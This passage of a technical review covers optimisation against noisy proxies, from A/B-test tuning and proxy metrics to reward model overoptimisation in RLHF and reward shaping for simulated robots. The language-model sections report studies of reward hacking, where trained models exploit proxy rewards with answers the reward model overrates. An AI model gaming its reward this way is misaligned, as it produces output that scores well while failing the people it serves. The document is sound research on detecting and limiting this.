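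Suppose τ = 1, the average outcome is 0, and a test with noise of standard deviation 1 measures an outcome of 1 at some setting. The model predicts 0.5 there, the same shrinkage as for the winner's curse. One length scale away, the covariance with the outcome at the tested setting is 0.61, and the model predicts 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.90. Far away, the prediction returns to 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

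The next step is to decide which setting to test. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a setting would beat the best outcome so far, f*, counting any shortfall as zero. If the model predicts μ with standard deviation σ, then

EI = (μ − f*)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (μ − f*)/σ

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative probability. The optimiser tests the setting with the highest EI, adds the result to the data, fits the model again and repeats. A high prediction raises EI, but so does a large uncertainty.

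### A lucky result as a false baseline

The formula assumes that f* is known exactly. If the best outcome so far is really 1.0 but noise raised its measured value to 2.0, the formula compares every untested setting with a result that no tested setting has achieved. The table shows how this changes the choice between three untested settings.

| Setting | Predicted outcome | Standard deviation | EI over 1.0 | EI over 2.0 |
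|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.0000 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.0002 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.0016 |

B and C have about the same expected improvement with the true baseline, but with the false one C has about eight times as much as B. A single lucky test therefore pushes the search towards settings with high uncertainty and poor predicted performance.

A simple fix is to replace the best measured result with the model's prediction for the best setting. This shrinks lucky results but still treats the baseline as certain. Letham and colleagues note that it also ignores the correlation between the baseline and the candidates. Suppose the best setting and two candidates all have the same predicted outcome, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. One candidate is close to the best setting and has a correlation of 0.9 with it, while the other is far away and uncorrelated.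 The nearby candidate will do well mainly if the best setting does too, so its true expected improvement is 0.09, compared with 0.28 for the distant one. The simple fix gives both 0.20. In Letham and colleagues' simulations, this fix tended to propose clusters of similar settings and explore too little.

Their own method, noisy expected improvement, averages over the possible baselines:

1. Draw one plausible set of true outcomes for all the tested settings from the Gaussian process.
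2. Treat these outcomes as exact, take the best as f*, and calculate the ordinary expected improvement of each candidate.
3. Repeat this for many draws and average the results.

A setting with one lucky result then provides the baseline in some draws but not in others. The draws also include the metrics that must stay within limits, because noise can make a setting appear to break a limit when it doesn't. In each draw, the method multiplies the expected improvement by the candidate's probability of meeting all the limits.

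Random sampling would require many draws, so Letham and colleagues use a quasi-random sequence, which spreads the draws more evenly. On one test problem, 16 quasi-random draws located the best candidate as accurately as 50 random ones.

### Results in simulations and at Facebook

Letham and colleagues compared their method with three others on four test functions with two or six parameters and one or two constraints. Each run had 50 noisy measurements in batches of five, and they repeated every run 100 times. Noisy expected improvement found the best settings on three functions. On the fourth, it tied with predictive entropy search, which chooses measurements to reduce uncertainty about where the optimum lies. One competitor used the same model with the simple remedy for the baseline. The two methods are identical without noise, so the difference in their results comes entirely from how they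 handle it. Letham and colleagues gave every method the true noise variance, which is fairly realistic because a large A/B test provides a good estimate of its own noise.

In a live test at Facebook, researchers tuned six parameters of an indexer, the part of a ranking system that selects items for the ranking model. They first tested 31 settings spread across the range of possible values. Their optimization method then proposed three more, and one of these met the constraint and did better on the objective than the existing setting and all of the first 31. The reported values are the Gaussian process's estimates, which already shrink lucky results. But the researchers didn't run another method for comparison, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the new treatment of noise.

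A second experiment tuned seven compiler settings for Facebook's servers to reduce processor time without increasing peak memory use. After testing 30 initial configurations, the method chose 70 more, nearly all of which used less processor time than the existing one. The 83rd configuration tested was the best, and Facebook included the resulting settings in the public version of its software.

Noisy expected improvement is always zero at a setting that has already been measured, so the method never measures the same setting twice. It reduces uncertainty about a setting by testing nearby ones, which works only if the parameters are continuous. When choosing between a few fixed options, it can't re-measure the leading option to check whether its good result was due to noise.

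### Adding a biased simulator

With 10 to 20 parameters, even a good rule for choosing tests may not be enough, so Letham and Bakshy added a simulator. It replays users' sessions with a different value model, applies the existing prediction models to the items the system would have shown, and adds up the predicted clicks or comments. This is much faster than a live test.

However, the simulator has a proxy gap. Its models learned from behaviour under the current ranking, so they become less reliable as the ranking changes. It also leaves out people's limited time and attention and tends to overestimate effects. Its results usually rose and fell with the live results, which might have been enough to find a maximum without constraints, but the team also needs the actual size of the effect to check whether a setting meets a limit.

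Letham and Bakshy fit one model to both kinds of measurement. The covariance between two outcomes is the spatial covariance κ(x, x′), which depends on how close the settings are, multiplied by a number that depends on whether each outcome is live or simulated. If both outcomes have the same variance and a correlation of ρ at any given setting, this is equivalent to

f_live(x) = ρ f_sim(x) + √(1 − ρ²) u(x)

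where u is a separate Gaussian process, independent of the simulator and equally smooth. The model estimates ρ from the data. Simulator runs provide information about the first term, but only live tests provide information about u.

This gives a limit on how much a biased proxy can help. Let E(n) be the average squared prediction error after n live tests without a simulator. Letham and Bakshy use a bound that Chai proved in 2009 for n_L live tests and n_S simulator runs:

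error ≥ ρ² E(n_L + n_S) + (1 − ρ²) E(n_L)

With unlimited simulator runs, only the second term remains. If ρ² is 0.8, the remaining error is at least 20% of the error from live tests alone. If ρ² is 0.09, it is at least 91%, so even a perfectly precise simulator barely helps.

The bound assumes that the length scales are already known. Estimating them takes many measurements, but the joint model can use simulator runs for this because it assumes that both outcomes have the same length scales. Letham and Bakshy tested a model that took its length scales and other covariance settings from the simulator but used no simulated outcomes in its predictions. It achieved much of the improvement, and practically all of it for the outcome with ρ² of 0.09. A biased proxy can therefore help estimate how quickly an outcome changes with each parameter, even when it is a poor guide to which settings are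 good.

The evaluation of the joint model covered 99 outcomes from 11 experiments, each with 20 live tests and 100 simulator runs. For most outcomes, a model with only the live tests did little better than predicting the average every time. The joint model made useful predictions for most outcomes and was never worse. For one outcome with a high ρ², two live tests and 90 simulator runs gave better predictions than 18 live tests alone. When ρ² was low, the simulator helped only with at least five live tests.

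One optimisation tuned 13 parameters under three constraints, using 160 simulator runs and 40 live tests. None of the first 20 live settings improved on the existing one while meeting the constraints, but later rounds produced several that did. In each of those rounds, the method proposed 30 settings, ran them all in the simulator, and used the updated model to choose about ten for live testing. Four other searches succeeded with 40 to 50 live tests each. No live search was run without the simulator for comparison. In 30 repeated runs on a synthetic problem, simulator data improved the result, and continuing to use the simulator between live batches improved it further.

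The simulator's bias also changed over time. The simulator replayed sessions from the hour in which it ran, and the same 100 settings gave different results several days later. More runs in the same hour would not have revealed this shift. Letham and Bakshy repeated some settings in every batch and treated each batch as a separate source with its own relation to the others.

### Choosing a proxy metric from past experiments

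The joint model corrects the simulator towards the live result, but the live result is itself a short-term measure. To find out which short-term measures are useful, a company can look at past experiments that also measured a long-term outcome. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in a new experiment and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

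quality = r / √(1 + e²/s²)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome across experiments, s is the standard deviation of the true effects on the proxy, and e is the standard deviation of the noise in the new experiment. Adding users lowers e but does not change r.

The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose that with a million users, one metric has r = 0.8 and e²/s² = 4, and another has r = 0.5 and e²/s² = 0.25. Their qualities are 0.36 and 0.45, so the second metric is better because its greater precision outweighs its lower relevance. With ten million users, the qualities are 0.68 and 0.49, so the first metric is better.

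Estimating r is difficult because the noise in the two metrics is correlated too. If one group happens to contain more of the enthusiastic users, it will have more clicks and more people who stay, even if the change being tested did nothing. In one synthetic example, Tripuraneni and colleagues give the true effects a correlation of 0.2 and the noise a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance. The measured effects then have a correlation of about 0.53, however many experiments there are. Their statistical model separates the true effects from the noise using the noise covariance, which can be estimated from the users in each experiment.

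They then combine several metrics with the weights that maximise quality. This is the same calculation as choosing investments for the best ratio of return to risk, so two metrics that measure much the same thing don't both get a large weight. The weights also change with the size of the experiment.

Tripuraneni and colleagues tested the method on 307 experiments from a large recommender system, combining three metrics and using separate experiments for fitting and testing. Their combination had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for an earlier way of combining the same metrics and 0.26 for the best single metric. If effects are normally distributed around zero, two quantities with a correlation of q have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(q)/π. Under this assumption, a proxy with a quality of 0.30 has the right sign about 60% of the time, compared with about 59% for 0.28, so even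 the better proxy is weak evidence about any single change.

The method assumes that future experiments resemble past ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues note that it may do poorly when conditions change a lot. Using the proxy could cause such a change, since developers who know that their launches depend on it may design features to raise it. Tripuraneni and colleagues also had only noisy estimates of the true long-term effects to compare with.

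### Estimating what the winners are worth

Past experiments can also give an inflated estimate of how much a decision rule would have gained. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, consider a rule that launches a change if it raises a proxy. The obvious estimate adds up the measured long-term effects of the changes the rule would have launched. But chance differences between groups of users can raise both the proxy and the long-term measure, so this estimate tends to be too high, a bias known as the winner's curse. It can even favour a proxy, such as clicks on misleading headlines, that is correlated with loyalty across users but doesn't increase it.

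In Chou and colleagues' simulations, with the standard values, including a million users per group, the obvious estimate is twice the true gain. Running more experiments of the same size makes this estimate more precise but does not correct it. They instead split the users of each experiment into parts, choose the winner using all but one part, and measure its effect on the part left out. With ten parts, each left out in turn, the estimate is about 4% too low for the same values, because each choice uses only nine tenths of the users.

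The researchers applied this method to 123 experiments at Netflix. The uncorrected estimate placed one new rule far above another, but after the correction they were about equal. The rule they recommended had an estimated gain 33% higher than the existing rule's, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09, and Netflix adopted it. Splitting users removes the effect of luck in choosing winners within each experiment, but not in choosing the best-looking rule. The researchers had tried several other rules, so the 33% may still be somewhat high.

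When some long-term outcomes have already arrived, they can correct a prediction for the remaining users. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, compares several ways of doing this. One of them, PPI++, estimates the effect as

D + λ(F_all − F_early)

where D is the difference in actual outcomes between the test groups among users whose outcomes have arrived. F_all and F_early are the predicted differences among all users and among those same early users. If the prediction model is biased, the bias affects both F terms and cancels on average, while the weight λ controls how much the predictions contribute.

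On public data from an email campaign with 64,000 customers, Chen hid outcomes at random and tried to recover the effect. An estimate that relied entirely on early signals was off by 24.9%, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 7.2% of the time. Comparing this estimate with PPI++ revealed a problem in 11% of the random splits. PPI++ is safer but gains less precision. It also needs the early users to be a random sample, and with 30,000 users and few purchases, its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 85% of the time.

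If an experiment measures the long-term outcome but with too much noise, a designer can use it together with a proxy. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) shows why relying on the proxy alone gets riskier as experiments grow. Some changes raise the proxy without affecting the long-term outcome, and larger experiments detect more of these proxy gains. In the paper's standard simulation, where the true effects on the two measures have a correlation of 0.8, a change with no effect on the long-term outcome passes a proxy-only test about 28% of the time with 1,000 users per group and about 45% of the time with 20,000.

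Chou therefore takes a weighted average of the two measured effects and shifts the weight towards the main outcome as the experiment grows. In 15 Netflix experiments with 50 variants, the proxy was clicks and the main outcome was plays. The best weights put all the weight on clicks below about two million users per group, 52% at five million and about 10% at 25 million. By Chou's estimates, the weighted average led to larger gains in plays than either measure alone at the sizes where both had some weight. The estimates don't measure whether people benefited from watching more.

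## Language models: searching for the point where each reward stops helping

Reinforcement learning changes a language model at every training step to raise a reward, so it has far more scope to exploit errors in a proxy than a company that tests a few dozen ranking settings. When the reward is a proxy, real quality often improves at first and then declines, which is called overoptimisation. Developers who know where the decline starts can stop there, but with several rewards they have to find that point for each one.

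### Gold reward rises and then falls

Tracking the decline with human judges would take a huge number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a reward model of six billion parameters. They treated its score, the gold reward, as the true objective and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies.

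They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, as in Tan and colleagues' translation experiments. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights instead.

To measure how far the optimisation had moved the model, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence. This is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of ln(p/p₀), where p is the probability of the answer under the optimised model and p₀ its probability under the original one. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. With d = √KL, the change in gold reward followed these curves:

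Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

A larger α means a greater benefit from optimisation, and a larger β means the benefit fades sooner. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n helps until d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers per prompt.

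Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. More labelled pairs also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty, a common safeguard, had only the effect of stopping early, since the gold reward at a given KL was the same with and without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this last result may depend on their training settings.

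Gao and colleagues mainly blame the fall on answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Evaluation noise can't explain the fall, because the gold model labelled every pair without random error and the curves are averages over many answers. The normal model of Goodhart's law can't explain it either, because that model never produces overoptimisation.

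The study used models from the GPT-3 family, so its coefficients are now of historical interest, but overoptimisation is still a problem. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that it arises from reducing complex human aims to a simple score, and that isolated fixes are not enough.

### Retraining the reward model in rounds

One remedy is to collect new labels on the optimised model's answers, train a new reward model on them and continue. Gao and colleagues calculated what this should achieve. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, each one adds (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and the sum is

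R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Using k rounds therefore adds βd ln k. Four rounds add 1.39βd and eight add 2.08βd, and each further doubling adds another 0.69βd. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances of the rounds can be added together.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment with four rounds, again using a large reward model in place of people. In the first round, the gold score became negative once KL exceeded about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high KL. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the pooled labels from all rounds so far worked better than using only the latest labels or a sample of the pool.

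The starting point for each round also mattered. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's model, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation. Restarting each round from the original model was more reliable. When each round restarts, the distances don't add up as they do in the formula, and the gain comes from a better reward model.

### Two rewards and their proxy points

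Developers often combine several rewards, each for a different aspect of quality. One reward may stop helping while another still helps, so there may be no good moment to stop the whole training run. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) looked for a separate limit for each reward.

They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of conversations in the DailyDialog dataset. One reward was METEOR, the word-matching metric from machine translation, which compared the model's line with the line in the transcript. The other reward was 1 if a classifier gave both lines the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information, and 0 otherwise.

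They used an average of other text metrics in place of human ratings. Half of the score came from three measures of overlap with the transcript: BLEU, SacreBLEU (a standardised version of BLEU) and ROUGE-2, which compares pairs of words. The other half came from three measures of the output's variety and length.

Moskovitz and colleagues define a reward's proxy point as the value beyond which the evaluation score falls. They trained the model on each reward alone, with five runs per reward and no KL penalty. The evaluation score rose and then fell for both rewards, which gave each a proxy point.

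These separate points can be wrong when the rewards are correlated, because training on one reward also changes the other. Suppose the evaluation score is

2m − m² + 2i − i²

where m and i are the increases in METEOR and intent, in suitable units. The best combination is m = 1 and i = 1, with a score of 2. If training on METEOR alone raises intent twice as fast, then i = 2m and the score along that run is 6m − 5m². It peaks at m = 0.6, where intent has already gone past its best value. The designer would conclude that METEOR stops helping at 0.6, although the fall comes from intent.

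Moskovitz and colleagues therefore plotted the evaluation scores from all ten runs against both rewards and fitted a polynomial surface of degree 10. They ignored regions with little data and took the surface's highest point as the joint proxy point. In later training, they used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

The location of this peak is uncertain. A full polynomial of degree 10 in two variables has 66 coefficients, and ten runs with 20 measurements each provide only about 200 points, all along the paths of those runs. None of the ten runs reached the predicted peak, and the highest point of a fitted surface is likely to be an overestimate (the winner's curse). Better evidence for the joint point is that training towards it gave higher evaluation scores than training towards the two separate points.

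### Holding each reward at its threshold

The usual approach adds the rewards together with fixed weights. Weights that work well for a short training run may work badly for a longer one, because the rewards keep rising and eventually pass their proxy points. Moskovitz and colleagues let the weights change during training. Their main method, ξ-PPO, builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It keeps the model as close as possible to the original, measured by KL divergence, while requiring each reward to equal its threshold.

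Each reward has a weight μᵢ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, which in simplified form changes according to

μᵢ ← μᵢ + η(θᵢ − vᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the threshold, vᵢ is the current average reward and η is a small step size. If the threshold for METEOR is 0.23, its weight rises when METEOR is at 0.20 and falls when it reaches 0.25. The weight can become negative, in which case training pushes METEOR back down. The method keeps the weights between −1 and 1. When they are low, training mainly keeps the model close to the original.

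A variant, µ-PPO, only requires each reward to be at least as high as its threshold. Its weights can't become negative, so they can't push a reward back down, and the intent reward kept rising past its proxy point. Both methods ended with higher evaluation scores than PPO with fixed weights, and ξ-PPO scored slightly higher than µ-PPO. The comparison was reasonably fair, because PPO used the best weights from ten preliminary runs, and finding the proxy points also took ten runs.

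A third version maximised both rewards but treated the thresholds as upper limits. It did worse, probably because it had to raise and restrain the same rewards, which made the weights oscillate. ξ-PPO was not completely stable either. In three runs, each three times the usual length, it held up better than fixed weights, but in one of them METEOR fell below its threshold after about twice the usual length, and the evaluation score dropped with it.

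The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. When they were 10% too low, the evaluation score rose faster at first, because the model reached them sooner and could then move back towards the original, but it levelled off at a lower value. When they were 10% too high, the aim of staying close to the original had little effect on training, both rewards rose past the useful point, and the evaluation score was also worse. A 10% error is large here, because the plots of the fitted surface cover intent scores from about 0.42 to 0.52, and 10% of 0.48 is about half of that range.

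### Searching for thresholds in a single run

Finding the proxy points took ten training runs before the real one could start. To avoid this cost, Moskovitz and colleagues used Nelder–Mead, the simplex method described earlier, to search for the thresholds during training. A candidate is a pair of thresholds, so the simplex is a triangle. The search works as follows:

1. Choose three pairs of thresholds by randomly changing the original model's own METEOR and intent scores.
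2. Train the model towards one pair with ξ-PPO, and measure the evaluation score when it gets there. Do the same for the other two.
3. Let Nelder–Mead propose a new pair from the three scores.
4. Continue training the same model towards the new pair, measure again and update the triangle.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the search ends, and the method returns the best pair in its triangle, which may not be the last one it tried. Starting near the original model's scores was important because random starting pairs often led Nelder–Mead to propose combinations the model couldn't reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score.

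The method also saves time in two other ways. It uses at most an eighth of the total steps to train towards any one pair, then evaluates the model even if it hasn't reached that pair. If a new pair is within 5% of an earlier one on both rewards, it reuses the earlier score.

The search ran for 256,000 training steps, twice the 128,000 of a normal run. That is about 18% of the 1,408,000 steps needed for ten preliminary runs and a final one. On one Nvidia A100 processor, the search took about 20 hours, while a normal run took 8 to 10, so eleven normal runs would take 88 to 110 hours. The search still achieved a higher evaluation score than PPO with tuned weights.

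Using fewer evaluations could matter even more if people had to provide them. Fitting the surface took about 200 evaluations, although its main features looked similar with 50. If every pair in the search used its full allowance of 32,000 steps, the whole run would include only eight evaluations, three for the first triangle and five for improving on it. The run can include more if the model reaches some pairs sooner.

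Some runs ended at the highest point of the fitted surface, but one ended at a lower local maximum. Nelder–Mead only compares nearby candidates, so it can miss a higher peak elsewhere. Restarting from a different triangle is the obvious remedy, but it would use up some of the saved computation.

### How much the search itself contributed

Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the region of reachable threshold pairs was small. There was a moderate chance that Nelder–Mead's first triangle already contained a good pair, which would have left little room for improvement. A useful control would be to try the same number of random pairs from this region and keep the best. If this did nearly as well, most of the benefit would come from training towards thresholds within a single run, and the choice of optimiser would hardly matter.

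The rule for reusing scores also makes a search's endpoint hard to interpret. Near an intent score of 0.48, 5% is 0.024, about a quarter of the plotted range. Once the triangle is small enough, the method assigns old scores to new pairs and gains no new information from them. A lucky score also stays in place, which is the failure that Barton and Ivey corrected. The search could therefore appear to converge when it has only stopped taking new measurements.

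The language model also keeps changing during the search, which makes scores hard to compare. Suppose the search measures one pair of thresholds after 30,000 steps and another after 200,000, and the second scores higher. The second pair may be better, or the model may have improved from the extra training. If the model doesn't reach a pair within its allotted training, the recorded score belongs to some other combination of rewards. Measuring the same model again reduces sampling noise but corrects neither problem. A clean comparison would train a fresh copy of the original model towards each pair, which would lose most of the saving in training.

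Even without these effects, two reward values don't determine the evaluation score. For one conversation, Moskovitz and colleagues show replies from three differently trained models, all with a METEOR score of 0.22 and an intent score of 1. Their evaluation scores are 0.64, 0.66 and 0.69. Plots made during the search show the model passing through a region with a high evaluation score on the way to its next pair of values. The search missed this region because it took no measurement there.

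Moskovitz and colleagues also tested the search with a third reward, using three runs, and it again beat PPO with about a third of the training steps. However, the added reward was BLEU, which makes up one sixth of the evaluation score, and the closely related SacreBLEU makes up another sixth. Because the third reward was itself part of the score treated as the truth, this is a weak test of how well the method works with more proxies.

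The evaluation score is the largest limitation. Moskovitz and colleagues chose its components so that both rewards would show overoptimisation, and they say they were not trying to model human preferences. The rise and fall in their experiment is therefore partly a result of the design. The experiment is useful for testing a search method, but a developer can't use it to learn which METEOR or intent values produce good conversation.

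One of the paper's examples shows the difference. A doctor tells a patient with a sore throat that an examination is necessary, and the patient speaks next. The ξ-PPO model wrote "What is your condition? Do you have any fever? No". This line got the highest evaluation score of the 18 samples, 0.70, even though it consists of the doctor's questions followed by an answer.

Moskovitz and colleagues note that all their methods need some access to the true objective, from people or from another AI system. They also note that the theory guarantees convergence only for averages over training, so the final model and weights may still be oscillating. They suggest that future work try more rewards, other tasks and other optimisers, such as Bayesian optimisation.

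Bayesian optimisation would suit the small number of measurements, and it could adjust lucky scores downward instead of treating them as exact. But its usual form also assumes that a candidate's average score stays the same whenever the search measures it. A search within a single training run would need to model the effect of training time, much as Letham and Bakshy treated simulator batches from different days as separate sources.

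### Constrained training in a later comparison

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested ξ-PPO on a larger, seven-billion-parameter language model. They used one learned reward model instead of several metrics, and an eight-billion-parameter gold model as the true objective. They ran ordinary PPO several times, noted where the gold reward began to fall, and used the most cautious of these values as the threshold.

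The constraint held the proxy reward near the threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. Training was also unstable, and answer length varied more erratically than with any other method in the comparison. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to tell when overoptimisation begins. Two models can have the same average proxy reward even when one gets it from answers that the proxy overrates.

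Dai and colleagues found direct evidence of such answers. They checked whether each answer contained tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model produces one at a time) that were extremely unlikely given the reward model's training data. In three PPO runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons between answers without such tokens, but only on 58% to 62% of those with them. The share of answers with unlikely tokens grew during training.

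Their own method assigns a very low value to these tokens and leaves the reward for other answers unchanged. In their experiments, the proxy and gold rewards both kept rising, and this method achieved the highest gold reward. It needs no reward threshold, but the developer still has to decide how unlikely a token must be to receive the low value. A probability limit of one in 10,000 worked well, while limits ten times higher or a thousand times lower slowed the improvement.

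The comparison tests the original proposal only indirectly. Dai and colleagues designed the winning method, and they changed how ξ-PPO limits its weights because their training had fewer steps. They used only one reward, so they couldn't test how well ξ-PPO balances several, which is its main purpose. They also fixed the threshold in advance instead of finding it with the Nelder–Mead search. Their result still bears on that search, which relies on each pair of thresholds having a stable evaluation score. If the true objective keeps changing while the rewards stay at their thresholds, the score depends on when it is measured.

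## Robot simulation: ranking reward functions by partly trained agents

The threshold search by Moskovitz and colleagues compared scores from different stages of a single training run. Usaratniwart and colleagues compare candidate rewards on more equal terms. In each round of their method, GERS (generalization via evolutionary reward shaping), they train a copy of the same agent on each candidate for the same number of steps. But the training is short, and the reward that helps most in a short run may not be the one that works best after longer training.

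GERS is meant for developers who can observe an agent fully in one environment but get only a score from its runs in others. One example is a program that looks for weaknesses in computer networks. Its developers can record everything it does in their own test network, while a client who runs it on a copy of a live network may be willing to share only a vulnerability score.

### The two-level problem

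The agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, is a neural network with parameters θ. During the search it trains on the reward

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + ν · φ(s, a)

Here r is the task's ordinary reward, φ(s, a) is a list of normalised values describing the robot's state s and action a, and ν contains one weight for each value. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has 11 state readings and 3 motor commands, so the search covers 14 weights, each between −5 and 5. For example, a positive weight on torso height gives the robot extra reward for staying upright.

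The two levels of the problem are

outer: choose ν to maximise J_val(θ*(ν))

inner: θ*(ν) is the θ that maximises J_train(θ; ν)

J_train is the return under the shaped reward r̂ in the training environment, and J_val is the average return under the ordinary reward r in the validation environments. CMA-ES is the optimizer for the outer level, and PPO is the optimizer for the inner level. PPO runs the current policy for a while, then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, while limiting how much each update can gain by changing these probabilities.

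Before the search, PPO trains a policy for 30 million steps on the ordinary reward. Each generation of the search then works as follows:

1. CMA-ES draws 60 sets of weights.
2. PPO trains 60 copies of the current policy for 81,920 steps, each on its own reward.
3. Each trained copy runs for 4 episodes in each of 25 validation environments, and the average of the 100 returns is its score.
4. CMA-ES updates its distribution from the scores, and the policy with the highest score becomes the starting point for the next generation.

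Usaratniwart and colleagues ran up to 100 generations on four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with five trials per task. In InvertedPendulum the agent balances a pole on a cart, while Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant are walking robots with one, two and four legs. The validation environments scale the torso's mass and either gravity (for the pendulum) or floor friction (for the others) by factors between 0.1 and 3. The training environment always uses the default values.

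A full search takes 100 × 60 × 81,920 training steps, or about 490 million, over 16 times as many as the pretraining. The pendulum search stopped early, so it took fewer. Validation can add as many as 600,000 episodes, which could require more simulation steps than the training if episodes run to the simulator's usual limit of 1,000 steps. But the 60 candidates can run in parallel, and the final policy has had only about 8 million steps of training since the pretraining.

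### Returns in new environments

The table shows the average return in 100 new environments from the same range, with the standard deviation across the five trials. Plain PPO is the pretrained policy. Domain randomisation trains a policy in many environments at once. Here it was trained for 50 million steps in the 25 validation environments and the default one.

| Task | Plain PPO | Domain randomisation | GERS |
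|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 527 ± 83 | 907 ± 39 | 927 ± 49 |
| Hopper | 622 ± 125 | 1,260 ± 298 | 1,674 ± 177 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 ± 1,462 | 4,956 ± 1,759 | 3,992 ± 619 |
| Ant | 2,155 ± 456 | 2,741 ± 511 | 2,566 ± 373 |

GERS had a higher average than plain PPO on every task, but none of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for eight comparisons, which required a p-value below 0.00625. No result could have passed, because with five trials per method, the rank test that Usaratniwart and colleagues used can't produce a two-sided p-value below 2/252, or 0.0079. GERS reached this minimum on InvertedPendulum and Hopper, where each of its five runs beat all five PPO runs. The same pattern with six trials per method would have passed, so those two gains are more convincing than "not significant" suggests.

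The comparison with domain randomisation is less clear. On HalfCheetah, domain randomisation scored 24% higher than GERS on average. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.55), but five trials are too few to show that the two methods are equally good. Domain randomisation also used about a tenth as many training steps as GERS, but it needs full access to environments that GERS treats as closed.

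The 25 validation environments seem to have been a good proxy for new ones from the same range, since validation and test returns rose together. Usaratniwart and colleagues also tested factors of up to 4.5. On most tasks, GERS still did well when the factor for one property exceeded 3, but returns dropped sharply when both factors did.

### A rising score without convergence

During the search, the validation scores rose and then levelled off. The standard deviations of the weights stayed large, though they would have shrunk if CMA-ES had been converging on the best weights. Usaratniwart and colleagues attribute the lack of convergence mainly to the short inner training. After 81,920 steps, the policies are not yet the best ones for their rewards, so the scores rank the rewards incorrectly and misdirect the search.

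They describe these false rankings as severe evaluation noise, but part of the error would recur at every measurement. Let F_K(ν) be the average validation return after K training steps with weights ν, starting from the current policy. The score is then

Y(ν) = F_K(ν) + t + v

where t is luck in the training run and v is luck in the validation episodes. More episodes reduce v, and more training runs reduce both t and v. Neither changes the difference between F_K and the return after full training.

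Suppose reward A leads to an average return of 1,200 after the short training and 1,500 after full training, while reward B leads to 1,100 and 1,800. Suppose also that t has a standard deviation of 100 and that returns from single episodes have a standard deviation of 500. With 100 episodes, v then has a standard deviation of 50. If the errors are independent and normal, the chance of ranking A, the worse reward, first is as follows.

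| Training runs per reward | Validation episodes per run | A ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 74% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 76% |
| 10 | 100 | 98% |

More measurement makes the wrong ranking more certain here. Usaratniwart and colleagues suggest noise-adaptive versions of CMA-ES for future work. These would help against lucky training runs if they repeated the training as well as the validation. But if ten short runs all favour A, the rankings would agree, and such a method might then use less computation.

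The diagnosis is untested because the reported experiments use only one training length. If the weights make little difference within 81,920 steps, the ranking depends mostly on luck, and the step size of CMA-ES stays about constant when rankings are random. Each generation also starts from a different policy, so the same weights can get a different score later.

A small experiment could help tell these explanations apart. The designer would train the 60 candidates of one generation twice, with different random seeds, and then continue training one set to ten times the original length. If the two short rankings disagree, training luck is a problem. If they agree with each other but not with the long ranking, the training is too short. The long set would take about 49 million steps, a tenth of a full search.

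### Longer training and its costs

Training every candidate ten times as long would bring the whole search to 4.9 billion steps. Training each one for 30 million steps, as long as the pretraining, would take 180 billion.

Longer training could also make the policies worse. Plain PPO's return in new environments improved early on, then stalled or became unstable, although its return in the training environment stayed high. Usaratniwart and colleagues therefore expect a much larger K to cause overfitting. The validation score would reflect this, so the search could still select rewards that overfit less. But if all the rewards lead to overfitting, even the best fully trained policy may do worse than one whose training stopped early.

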